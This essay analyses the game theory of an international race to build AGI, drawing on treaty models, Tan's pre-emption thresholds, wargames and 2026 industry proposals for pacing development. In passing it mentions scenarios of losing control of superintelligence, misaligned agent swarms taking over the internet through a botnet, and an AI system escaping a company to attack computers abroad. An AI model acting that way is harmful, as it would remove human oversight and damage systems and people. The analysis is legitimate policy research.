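Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which a state would build superintelligence anyway. The United States is close to building it and sees a 10% risk of losing control. If it stops, it sees a 20% chance that China will go ahead, which it considers just as bad as losing control, so it builds. At a 10% risk, it would stop only if it were at least 90% sure that China would hold back. Adding the dangers of war and of a coup would lower that threshold. If the total risk of building were 40%, for example, 60% confidence would be enough. Katzke and Futerman say that an agreement needs much less than certainty, but that is true only if the risk is well above the 10% in their example.

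In their last table, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise the payoff of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, arguing that cooperation would reduce the dangers of AI and perhaps also of war. The result is a clear stag hunt, but it assumes that states could cooperate effectively, which Aschenbrenner doubts. They also intend the numbers only to rank the outcomes, so the table cannot show how much trust the states would need.

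Aschenbrenner thinks that a state that breaks the treaty will almost certainly win, which in Abraham and colleagues' model means that *x* is close to zero. In the example with *c* = 3, the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma if *x* falls below 0.125, or if *x* stays at 0.25 but the prize *A* rises from 10 to more than 14. His critics reply that whatever makes the prize larger also makes the danger larger. Aschenbrenner, like Katzke and Futerman, assumes well-informed governments that care about survival, so the dispute is mostly about how quickly a state that cheats could win and how large the danger is compared with the prize, both of which are hard to estimate. The critics have shown that a race need not be a prisoner's dilemma, but mutual racing is also an equilibrium of a stag hunt.

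### The security dilemma

States that want only to be safe can still end up racing. A country arms itself for protection, its neighbour sees a threat and arms as well, and both become less secure. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, and the standard account is Robert Jervis's article *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). Abraham and colleagues cite it and note that the problem is worst when nobody can tell offensive capabilities from defensive ones.

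AI often makes it hard to tell whether a rival is preparing to defend itself or to attack. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), point out that AI tools for defending a computer network have much the same design as tools for attacking one, and that drones built to monitor farmland could, with small adjustments, scout or strike a battlefield. A government may buy such systems only for defence, but its rival has to consider their other uses. In a stag hunt, this lowers the rival's estimate of *p*, the probability that the government will show restraint. If the estimate falls below the threshold at which restraint is worthwhile, the rival races, and the first government takes this as confirmation of its original fears.

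Sarah Kreps argues in the same volume that the main danger is a long period before AGI in which states have to guess at one another's capabilities and intentions. She thinks a faster and more open race could be safer because it would shorten that period. Miles Brundage, another contributor, answers that speed is itself dangerous because it leads companies and countries to neglect safety and security. Kreps's proposal also depends on states staying open while they race, but a state that fears losing has good reason to hide its progress.

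Karl Mueller, also writing in the volume, is cautious about whether one side could end the dilemma by showing restraint first. Reputations change slowly, and foreign governments notice whatever fits their existing suspicions, so restraint may not improve their opinion much. A state can also reassure a rival by leaving itself open to punishment, but then it cannot fully protect its data centres. Mueller favours measures that make a country safer without threatening anyone, such as making its AI infrastructure more resilient and improving its ability to trace cyberattacks. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* similarly proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

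Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that describing AI development as a race is risky even if there is no race, because the description can help to start one. Suppose two countries are in the stag hunt above, and each thinks the other is 70% likely to show restraint. A minister in one country then declares that winning is all that matters. If this lowers the other country's estimate to 60%, racing becomes its best choice, and the minister's country then has to race too. In a prisoner's dilemma, the speech would make no difference because both countries would already be racing.

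Later work by Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025), cited by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, found that neither public statements nor the available evidence on investment supported the claim that China was racing to AGI. American talk of a Chinese race may therefore have been premature. Mueller advises the leading country not to exaggerate the military power of AGI to a nervous rival. He doubts that Washington could do much to prevent such exaggeration, because companies have more influence over how people see AGI and can attract investment by exaggerating.

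### Checking on a rival

Verification means checking whether the parties to an agreement are keeping it. As Katzke and Futerman point out, it does not change their payoffs. But in a stag hunt, a country will prefer to hold back as long as it is confident enough that its rival is doing the same.

Imperfect inspections can be enough. Suppose a country thinks its rival is 50% likely to be keeping the agreement and needs to be two thirds sure. An inspection that catches only half of all cheats, and never accuses an honest country, is just good enough. Of 100 such rivals, 50 honest ones and 25 cheats would pass, so two thirds of those that passed would be honest. But if the country were only 20% sure at first, the inspection would have to catch seven cheats out of eight. The countries that distrust each other most therefore need the most thorough inspections, but are probably the least willing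 to allow them.

Inspections alone would not secure restraint in a prisoner's dilemma, because each party does better by racing even when it is sure the others will hold back. The parties would also need a penalty for cheating, which would change the payoffs in the same way as anticipated guilt. If inspectors caught only half of all cheats, the penalty would have to be twice as large to have the same effect as one that every cheat faced.

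Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that penalties for breaking an AGI treaty would have to be very severe, and they find few concrete proposals beyond economic sanctions. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that states threaten to sabotage any project that comes close to superintelligence, with cyberattacks if possible and missiles as a last resort. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this might gain time. But they warn that if projects became hard to hack, states could threaten only missile strikes, and a state might bomb a data centre because it was wrong about what was inside.

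Inspections also reveal secrets. According to Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose work Katzke and Futerman discuss, this is the main reason arms control is so rare. An inspector has to see enough to confirm compliance, but that information may also help an enemy. Vaynman and Volpe have since argued that the problem is worst for technologies whose military and civilian uses look alike and that are spread throughout a country's economy and armed forces. Inspectors then need deep access, which exposes a great deal. Nuclear power was easier to inspect because its facilities are separate, so a visit to a reactor reveals little about a country's conventional forces.

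Vaynman and Volpe conclude that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control, since checking a general-purpose model would probably mean revealing its algorithms, its training data and how its owner uses it. Katzke and Futerman apply the same theory and accept that states cannot control AI in general, but they are optimistic about controlling superintelligence. They think a superintelligence project would stand out because it would need enormous data centres that satellites can see. They also argue that no economy would yet depend on a system that did not exist. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into chips could provide further evidence.

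The two pairs disagree largely because Vaynman and Volpe are thinking of limits on how armies use AI, whereas Katzke and Futerman are thinking of a ban on one kind of very large project. But a satellite can show that a data centre exists without showing what a company is training there. Abraham and colleagues observe that technology companies openly pursue AGI, and a company could use the same buildings and chips for an ordinary commercial model and for a forbidden one. Inspectors would probably need some access to the computing, which would again risk exposing secrets.

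Vaynman and Volpe do not expect states to control AI itself, so they suggest that the leading states and companies form a cartel to keep military AI recognisable, for example by requiring digital watermarks or separate hardware. This could ease the security dilemma by letting each side see more of what the other's weapons can do, but it would not limit how fast anyone develops more capable AI.

An early agreement would probably be easier to verify than a late one. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that inspectors' work would be harder if better algorithms reduced the computing a project needs, or if developers learned to spread training over many sites. Vaynman and Volpe add that habits of openness are hard to reverse. Iran had more trouble hiding its nuclear work because it had accepted international safeguards before it began to pursue weapons capabilities.

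## Does a greater shared danger stop the race?

In the treaty models above, rivals find it easier to hold back when their shared disaster would be worse. Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that the size of the disaster does not affect a race once it is under way. In Tan's model, two countries can rationally race to deploy AGI even though each expects to lose by doing so.

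### Why the danger cancels out

The first country to deploy AGI is the leader and pays a cost *I*. With probability π the AGI is safe and worth *V*. The leader keeps a share 1 − *S* of that, and the other country, the follower, gets *S*. If the AGI is unsafe, the result is a catastrophe that costs each country *D*. The expected payoffs are

leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

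A country deciding whether to go first compares the two. The expected cost of catastrophe, (1 − π)*D*, is the same in both, so it disappears when one payoff is subtracted from the other. What remains is (1 − 2*S*)π*V* − *I*. Leading is therefore better than following once the prize *V* is above the pre-emption threshold,

*I*/((1 − 2*S*)π)

which does not depend on *D*. Tan compares this with a survival threshold, above which the leader's own expected payoff is positive:

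(*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/((1 − *S*)π)

Suppose *I* is 1, π is 0.5 and the loser gets nothing. Each country then wants to deploy first if the prize is above 2. But deployment is worth its risk only if the prize is above 12 when *D* is 10, or above 102 when *D* is 100. At a prize of 5, the leader expects −3.5 and the follower −5 when *D* is 10. When *D* is 100, the leader expects −48.5 and the follower −50. Leading is better by 1.5 in both cases.

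Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". It runs from 2 to 12 in the first case and from 2 to 102 in the second. (Tan's Proposition 3 reverses a sign. The gap that widens is the survival threshold minus the pre-emption threshold.) A larger *D* makes more of the deployments bad bets, but it does not make anyone deploy earlier, because the trigger stays at 2.

Safety research narrows the region but does not remove the incentive to go first. If π rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the survival threshold for *D* = 10 falls from 12 to 2.2. The pre-emption threshold also falls, from 2 to 1.1, because the leader is more likely to collect the prize.

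### What if the rival would also wait?

Tan assumes that the rival will accelerate, so a country that does not lead must follow. But the rival might wait too, in which case neither would deploy and the alternative to leading would be the status quo, which is worth 0. With a prize of 5 and *D* = 10, waiting would then be better than leading, which is worth −3.5.

Tan's comparison with nuclear deterrence depends on the same point. In Tan's version of the Cold War, a country that does not strike first survives, so striking first is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π. This is the survival threshold with *S* = 0, and it rises with *D*. The nuclear result differs only because Tan assumes that a country that waits will be safe. In an article for the Lowy Institute, Tan calls it a delusion to think that deterrence will save us from an AGI race, but that conclusion follows only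 if waiting cannot bring safety.

We can add mutual waiting to the model by assuming that if both countries try to deploy, each is equally likely to be first. With the same numbers as before, the best choices are as follows.

| Prize if *D* = 10 | Prize if *D* = 100 | If the rival waits | If the rival deploys | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Below 2** | **Below 2** | Wait | Wait | No race |
| **2 to 12** | **2 to 102** | Wait | Deploy | Stag hunt |
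| **12 to 22** | **102 to 202** | Deploy | Deploy | Prisoner's dilemma |
| **Above 22** | **Above 202** | Deploy | Deploy | Both gain on average from racing |

The suicide region is therefore a stag hunt. With a prize of 15, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if *D* is 10 and in a stag hunt if *D* is 14. Abraham and colleagues found the same change, and Tan's cancellation also occurs in their model when the rival is already racing.

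A greater danger also reduces how much a country must trust its rival before it holds back. If the prize is 5 and *D* is 10, waiting is the better choice when the rival is at least 18% likely to wait. If *D* is 100, a 1.5% likelihood is enough.

Mutual waiting may not last, though. Suppose the prize is growing and both countries plan to wait until it reaches 13, with *D* still at 10. At that point each would deploy regardless of what the other did, and each would have an expected payoff of −2.25 because it may come second. A country that deployed earlier, at a prize of 12.9, would get 0.45. Its rival can foresee this and deploy earlier still, and the same reasoning repeats down to a prize of 2. Economists have long studied such pre-emption. Tan builds on their work but does not solve for the timing, because the thresholds come from a single comparison at the moment of deployment.

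The reasoning works only if somebody is sure to deploy eventually. If *D* is 100 and neither country expects the prize ever to reach 102, the reasoning has no starting point. But Tan assumes that safety research can eventually make AGI almost perfectly safe, and any prize above 1 would then be worth taking. So the countries would need a way to keep each other from deploying early, even if both were content to wait for now.

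Danger can lead a country to hold back even when its rival is certain to race, if holding back makes a disaster less likely. In the model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a state that races and wins has a 15% risk of losing control of its superintelligence. A state that pauses takes no such risk, and it still beats a racing rival 18% of the time if the two are equal and the contest is winner-takes-all with little technological uncertainty. The formulas imply that if losing control is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good, a state should pause when its rival pauses. If it is at least 8.9 times as bad, the state should pause even when its rival races.

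If a pausing state could never win, that second threshold would be infinite, because the danger would cancel out as it does in Tan's model. An 18% chance of victory seems high for a state that has really stopped work. Tan's assumption is probably more accurate for a complete moratorium, and the other model's for a state that only slows down.

These thresholds differ between unequal states. Suppose one state has a lead that would give it an 88% chance of winning if both made the same choice. It should pause even against a racing rival once losing control is 1.4 times as bad as victory is good. The trailing state should keep racing against a paused leader until that ratio reaches about 3.6. Between those values, the leader pauses and the trailing state races, so fear of disaster can stop only the more capable side.

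Fudenberg and Koh also find that enough danger stops a race, because a leading firm that pauses reduces the danger for as long as its rival is behind. The outcome depends on where the rate of disaster falls relative to two cutoffs. In the formulas below, *g* is the speed of safety progress as a share of the top speed of development, α is the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and β is the rate at which that profit shrinks with its rival's capability. If the rate of disaster is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), firms that start level cannot sustain restraint. If it is above (1 − *g*)α, perpetual racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader gains by pausing for a while even if its rival never slows. Between the cutoffs, the firms face the stag hunt described earlier.

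With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If safety progress speeds up to *g* = 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research therefore makes restraint easier to sustain here, because a firm that stays within safe limits gives up less growth. This is the opposite of the risk compensation that Stafford and colleagues found.

The recent history of AI does not settle the dispute. Tan notes that the race between the United States and China accelerated in 2024 and 2025, while experts were warning of extinction, and considers this consistent with the model. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* points to open letters, the Bletchley Declaration that 28 countries signed in 2023, and new government safety institutes as signs that states increasingly fear losing control, which would make a moratorium more likely. Both could be right about the facts, but the expected prize was also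 growing in those years, so we cannot tell whether the warnings had no effect or the race would have been faster without them.

### The saviour premium

So far both countries have agreed on how safe the AGI would be. Suppose instead that each thinks its own system would be safer than its rival's. If the loser gets nothing, the advantage of leading over following becomes

π_self *V* − *I* + *D*(π_self − π_rival)

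The cost of catastrophe no longer cancels, because a country that lets its rival lead expects a greater chance of disaster. Tan calls the last term the "saviour premium". It lowers the pre-emption threshold to

(*I* − *D*(π_self − π_rival))/π_self

If *D* is 10 and a country believes that its AGI would be safe with probability 0.5 and its rival's with probability 0.4, the premium is 1. That equals the cost of deployment, so the threshold falls from 2 to zero. The country would deploy an AGI with no economic value to prevent its rival from deploying a more dangerous one. If *D* were 5, the threshold would fall only to 1. So if two governments are equally confident in their own safety work, the one that fears disaster more may race harder.

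Tan finds this reasoning in statements by Amodei, Musk and Altman, who have all justified building AI partly by the danger of leaving it to others. These statements are weak evidence of the speakers' motives, since a founder who mainly wanted money could say the same. Whether the argument excuses anyone is a separate, moral question.

A country that is right about its advantage reduces the risk by going first, from 60% to 50% in the example. But both countries may believe they are the safer one, and at least one must be wrong. If they agreed on which was safer, a greater danger would deter the less safe one. A country that put its own safety at 0.4 and its rival's at 0.5 would want to go first only if the prize were above 5, compared with 2.5 if it thought both were at 0.4.

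Haste can also erase a country's safety advantage over its rival. In Tan's model, the probability of safety, π, equals 1 − e^(−λτ), where τ is the time spent on safety research and λ is the speed of learning. If a country with a π of 0.5 cuts this time by about a quarter, its π falls to 0.4, the same as that of the rival it wanted to forestall. And if the rival would have waited, even a country that keeps its π at 0.5 needlessly creates a 50% risk of catastrophe by going ahead.

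Tan presents the premium as a formal version of the "unilateralist's curse", which Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg describe in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). When several people who all want what is best for everyone can each take an action that affects the whole group, and each relies on personal judgement, somebody will take the action more often than is good for the group. For example, if five laboratories could each release a harmful system, and each independently has a one-in-five chance of mistaking it for beneficial, the chance that at least one releases it is 67%. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, starts from a similar problem at auctions, where the winner may have paid too much because every other bidder thought the item was worth less.

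But the two ideas have different causes. The curse can arise without rivalry or a prize. The laboratory that acts is the one that most underestimates the harm, so a higher estimate would make it less likely to act. A saviour may judge the harm correctly and still act, because it expects that a worse rival will act if it doesn't, and a higher estimate of the harm makes it more eager to act first.

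Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose a "principle of conformity" that discourages people from acting alone. It might restrain a laboratory that had misjudged a release, but a saviour would ignore the principle if it thought its rival would do the same. A forum post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, objects to the principle more generally and points out that the historical record does not clearly support it, as its proposers concede.

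### Making the leader pay or the loser gain

Tan expects voluntary pauses to fail because they don't change the payoffs, and proposes two ways to change them. One is a penalty that only the leader pays. The leader would put money into escrow or a catastrophe bond before deploying AGI, and would forfeit the money if it deployed without an independent safety certificate, even if no harm followed. The money has to be set aside in advance, and forfeited without waiting for harm, because there might be nobody left to collect a penalty after a catastrophe.

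Let *K* be the size of the deposit. If the certifier approves every safe system and rejects every unsafe one, a leader expects to lose (1 − π)*K*. The follower loses nothing, so this cost does not cancel. When the loser gets no share of the prize, the pre-emption threshold becomes

(*I* + (1 − π)*K*)/π

Tan sets the deposit *K* at 2*D*, because someone deciding for both countries would count the catastrophe once for each country. With *D* = 10, a deposit of 20 raises the threshold from 2 to 22, the point at which deployment is worth its risk to the two countries together. A deposit of 10 would be enough to close the suicide region as Tan first defines it.

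Tan concedes that no company or state could post twice the cost of global ruin, and sees the deposit as most useful against severe but survivable disasters. Smaller deposits would still help. A deposit of 2 raises the threshold in the example from 2 to 4. But for a country that believes in a safety advantage of 0.5 against 0.4, the same deposit only offsets the saviour premium and brings the threshold back to 2. Tan also concedes that a country might gladly forfeit its deposit to dominate the world. Rival states would also first have to agree on who collects the money.

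Anticipated guilt would work like the deposit if the people who deployed AGI expected to feel it and no one else did. Tan does not discuss guilt, so this is an inference. To close the suicide region, those people would have to dread the guilt as much as the catastrophe itself, which seems unlikely if the catastrophe is extinction.

Tan's other remedy is to give the loser part of the prize. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause" of this kind in 2020, and Tan envisages a treaty that would redistribute the profits from AGI. Small shares have little effect. In the example, giving the loser 20% raises the pre-emption threshold from 2 to 3.3, and giving it 40% raises the threshold to 10. Raising it to 22 requires a share of just over 45%. If *D* is 100, the loser must get 49.5% before the countries wait as long as their joint interest requires. If the prize is split equally, neither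 country gains by going first, however large the prize is. Each would rather be second, because the leader also bears the cost of deployment.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner would gain a decisive advantage. If they are right, the loser keeps something even without a treaty. On these figures, however, that would make little difference to the threshold unless the race were far from winner-takes-all.

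The main weakness of prize-sharing is that the winner might not share. Tan assumes that the first country to build safe AGI could dominate every other. Such a country could break the treaty, and its rival would know this in advance. A promise to share is more believable between companies under one government. It is also more believable if the winner's advantage is small, but then there is less need for it.

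Tan also favours inspections, but warns that they could cause a sprint at the end. A leader that knows its rival is years away can take its time, while a trailing country that learns its rival is about to deploy may rush to deploy an unsafe system first. Fudenberg and Koh can be more optimistic about openness because no single deployment decides the contest in their model, which leaves the other firm time to react. In the model, a firm that can hide its progress for longer builds a bigger lead before its rival responds, so outside evaluators who reveal that progress can make restraint easier to sustain.

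Other proposals would make rivals more likely to wait. In *Who's Driving?*, Young (2025) imagines a consortium whose members register their training plans in advance, share their models and lose access within 72 hours of a verified breach. Young argues that frequent audits and severe penalties could keep the members cooperating. But the proof is only a sketch, and it relies on a theorem for games that never end and in which every move is observed, whereas Young's audits miss one cheat in five and AGI might end the game. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments and a cautious public developer can each help in some circumstances.

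### Would a limited disaster slow the race?

Tan predicts that a "warning shot" would not slow the race by itself. Some people expect such an event, a disaster serious enough to frighten governments into cooperation but not to destroy them. Tan's examples include a trading system that sets off a financial collapse and a power-grid system that cuts off hospitals. The disaster might convince both countries that *D* is larger than they had thought, but *D* has no effect on the pre-emption threshold. If each country thinks it is the safer one, a larger *D* even speeds up the race. The disaster would help only if it led governments to adopt penalties or prize-sharing.

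This prediction assumes that a disaster changes only what people believe about *D*. But a disaster could also show them that the technology is less safe than they thought. If both countries lowered their estimate of π from 0.5 to 0.25, the pre-emption threshold would rise from 2 to 4. So a warning shot could delay deployment under Tan's formula, because a leader would be less likely to collect the prize.

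A disaster could also affect what the countries expect of each other. A public disaster would frighten both, and each would know that the other had seen it. In the example above, where a larger *D* cut the trust a country needed for restraint from 18% to 1.5%, even a small increase in trust could be enough. Tan's prediction is most plausible where each side is convinced that the other will deploy whatever happens.

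A disaster's effect on the race may depend on whose system caused it. Suppose a country puts its own safety at 0.5 and its rival's at 0.4, with *D* = 10. If its own system fails and it lowers its estimate of its own safety to 0.4, the saviour premium disappears and its threshold rises from zero to 2.5. If the rival's system fails and the country lowers its estimate of the rival's safety to 0.3, the premium doubles, and the country would deploy even an AGI that lost money. Developers could therefore race harder after an accident they blame on one careless rival, but become more cautious after one they blame on the technology they all use.

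The research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) leaves open how a warning shot could lead to useful change. It suggests studying how people reacted to comparable past events, and whether researchers could stage convincing demonstrations under controlled conditions so that governments would not have to wait for a real disaster.

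## What have people, companies and governments done when restraint depended on others?

The models differ on whether fear of a shared disaster can hold a race back. Economists have tested a simpler version of the question in laboratory experiments framed around climate change. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) started from the usual view of climate talks as a prisoner's dilemma and asked what happens to cooperation when there is a danger threshold and nobody is sure where it lies.

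### A threshold that nobody can see

*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* describes the design that such experiments share. Each member of a group receives some money and decides how much to spend on imaginary cuts in emissions. If the group's total is too low, it crosses a threshold and everyone suffers a heavy loss. Groups coordinate well and stay on the safe side when players know where the threshold is, but when they don't, cooperation collapses and catastrophe is almost certain.

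An example with invented numbers shows why. Ten players can each give up to €10, and a catastrophe costs each of them €15. If everyone knows that the group needs €50 to prevent it, the game is a stag hunt. A player who expects the other nine to give €45 can save €15 by giving the last €5, but a player who expects the others to give nothing will also give nothing, because no one can reach €50 alone.

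Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and €100. The average is still €50, but each euro now lowers the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to the player who gives it. This uncertainty turns the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. Nobody gives anything and everyone loses €15, although if all ten had given their €10, they would have been safe and lost only €10 each.

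Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be is less harmful. If the catastrophe cost each player either €10 or €20, with equal probability, the last €5 needed to prevent it would still save each player €15 on average.

Players can also tolerate a little uncertainty about the threshold. In the example, giving is worthwhile as long as the range of possible thresholds is narrower than €15, because each euro given then reduces the expected loss by more than a euro. Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, predicted a dividing line of this kind and tested it in the laboratory. Their players were highly sensitive to which side of the line they were on, as the theory had predicted. The tolerable range widens when the catastrophe is worse. If the loss in the example were €30, players could tolerate a range of up to €30.

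AI developers face a very uncertain threshold, because no one can say what level of capability would be too much. Amodei worried in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, but that is one person's guess about one kind of disaster. If the experiments' results apply to AI, which is an inference, research that narrowed down where the danger begins could make restraint easier even before it made any system safer.

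Two differences suggest that restraint is harder in AI than in these experiments. The players were not competing for a prize, and they could make up for a member who gave nothing. In the example with the known threshold, the other nine would each have to give about €5.56, which is still worth it. In AI, one reckless developer might cause the disaster however careful the others were. But groups that faced an uncertain threshold still cooperated more than groups that faced none, so warnings about a dangerous threshold may do some good even if nobody knows where it is.

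### Playing out the race

In role-playing exercises, rivals again compete for a prize, and they can also negotiate, spy and lie. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, draw on 43 games of Intelligence Rising, which three of them ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Teams of players represent technology companies and governments, such as those of the United States and China. In each two-year turn, a team chooses two policy actions and divides its research effort among projects. The teams choose at the same time and can keep their choices secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, often using dice.

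Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly. In those games, the facilitator could secretly ask each team whether it would comply or try to cheat, and cheating was harder if the players had worked on verification. Usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity tried to cheat. Gruetzemacher and colleagues give an example in which Microsoft signs a treaty not to advance capabilities until all the safety research is complete, then secretly advances them anyway. Audits might expose this, but players rarely made them a priority.

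In almost every game, when a team was about to deploy the most advanced AI, the facilitator offered it the chance to wait. No team ever delayed over imminent safety concerns. Many players knew about the risks, and the company teams had spent much of the game telling governments how important safety was.

Some players paused before AGI, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues report often prevented a catastrophe, although they think such caution may be less realistic. The game's format may partly explain why teams could stop early but not at the end. Players know which turn is last, so the threat of retaliation is gone when they decide whether to deploy. Real developers don't know which round is the last, so they might be somewhat more restrained.

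In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to prevent deployment. Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to think that rivals need to agree in advance that each may keep its independence and form of government, whoever wins. Such a guarantee would lower enmity, because a rival's safe success would no longer threaten a state's survival. They admit that it is hard to see what would stop the winner from breaking the agreement.

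These findings are the impressions of three people who designed the game, judged the players' moves and helped to write the paper. They had record forms for only 17 of the 43 games, and mostly describe how often something happened with words such as "few" and "common". Some results also follow from the rules. For example, governments in the game tended to react too late, but the designers had made companies race ahead unless governments acted early. The players were mostly young, well-educated Europeans and North Americans, so the China team's responsible behaviour shows how such people imagine China. Players also face no real consequences when they gamble with humanity in a game.

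The refusal to delay is still striking, because these players were unusually well informed. In at least 10 of the games, more than half of them worked in AI development or governance. There is therefore less reason to hope that better information about the danger would change the result.

RAND, an American research institute, has run a different kind of exercise, in which participants advise the US president during a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Participants first receive intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company asks for government support because it has passed a performance threshold that it says amounts to AGI.

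Participants who worried most about falling behind China advised speeding up American development or obstructing China's. Those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach a general understanding with China. Participants who believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. All of them had to rely on technical claims by China and by a company that wanted money, and they wanted the government to be better able to judge such claims itself.

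Two Moonshots can't show whether China would hold back if others did, because the scenario fixes China's decision in advance. It does show that some people will look for an agreement even after hearing that the rival has started to race. They were proposing an entente that would also change what China did, not restraint by their side alone. The exercises are also short, at two hours each according to Girven, who describes the wider programme of 52 runs of nine scenarios. In Intelligence Rising, the best outcomes came from trust that the players had built over several simulated years.

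### A promise to pause

Competition has tested the promise of restraint in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* explains that the policy lists extra safeguards Anthropic must introduce as its models reach specified levels of capability and risk. The policy used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals were doing.

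Anthropic dropped that pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic built the new version around published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

The new condition resembles the behaviour of the leading team in the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, which takes more precautions the further ahead it is. Such a leader is careful out of self-interest, even without a promise. A promise matters most in a close race, where holding back puts a company at a serious disadvantage, and Anthropic withdrew its promise for that case. If two companies were level and both followed the new rule, neither would have to pause, however dangerous their models became.

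There is a reasonable argument for the change. If a careful company stops while an equally capable but careless one continues, the world may end up with the careless company's system. A pledge that everyone expects a company to break under pressure also does little to reassure its rivals. But Anthropic could have promised to stop if its rivals stopped. The promise it made applies only when rivals are well behind, which gives an equal competitor little reason to slow down first.

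AI companies also had no common standard that could have made one company's pause part of a joint pause. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noted in 2024 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had each written a different safety framework and had made little visible progress in coordinating them.

### Attempts at joint restraint in 2026

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 asked the US government for help but did not themselves promise to slow down. They included the chief scientists of Meta and Thinking Machines and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind, but those who added comments did so in a personal capacity. No company had committed itself to anything, so outsiders had nothing to check.

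The statement could still be useful in a stag hunt. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination might be needed. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A researcher at OpenAI who privately wants a slowdown may still assume that people at Google don't. That assumption is harder to keep after more than a thousand people have publicly signed the same text. Schulman also wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms without waiting for the government.

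In September, Amodei proposed three steps that depend on others to very different degrees. In the first, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, for as long as it develops AI. The evaluators would report incidents, check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, and examine both its training methods and its finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step immediately, regardless of what its rivals did.

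The second step is an agreement among companies in democratic countries on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. The third is coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic could not take either step alone, and both depend on verification. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei's view that voluntary standards will work better once permanent evaluators can verify them. So although the first step slows nobody down by itself, it could give companies the confidence in their rivals that the second step requires.

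Rivals accepted the least demanding part of the plan. Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and said OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* observes that neither reply was a full endorsement and that Musk's mentioned no particular policy. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

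Musk then narrowed the idea. Outlook India reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. This would protect people from the misuse of new models. It would do little about Amodei's first worry, that companies increasingly use AI to build the next generation of AI, because they can do that with models they never release.

The third step needs the cooperation of the American and Chinese governments, and both reacted badly. Trump rejected a slowdown. Alberto also quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI development and preserve American dominance.

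The Chinese suspicion has some basis in the plan. Amodei insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States, and he supports restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. He also wants stronger protection against the theft of models and against unauthorised distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of someone else's. China would be joining a slowdown while its rival worked to keep it behind. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, the trailing state must fear disaster much more than the leader does before it will pause, and terms that keep it behind don't give it another reason to do so. But in Amodei's view, dropping the restrictions would shrink the lead that makes it safe for American companies to slow down.

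Governments did reach two limited agreements that month. On 25 September, the United States announced a series of talks with China and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Neither country agreed to slow its AI development. The channel might still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, for example if an AI system escaped from a company in one country and attacked computers in the other. But it depends on each government reporting its own failures.

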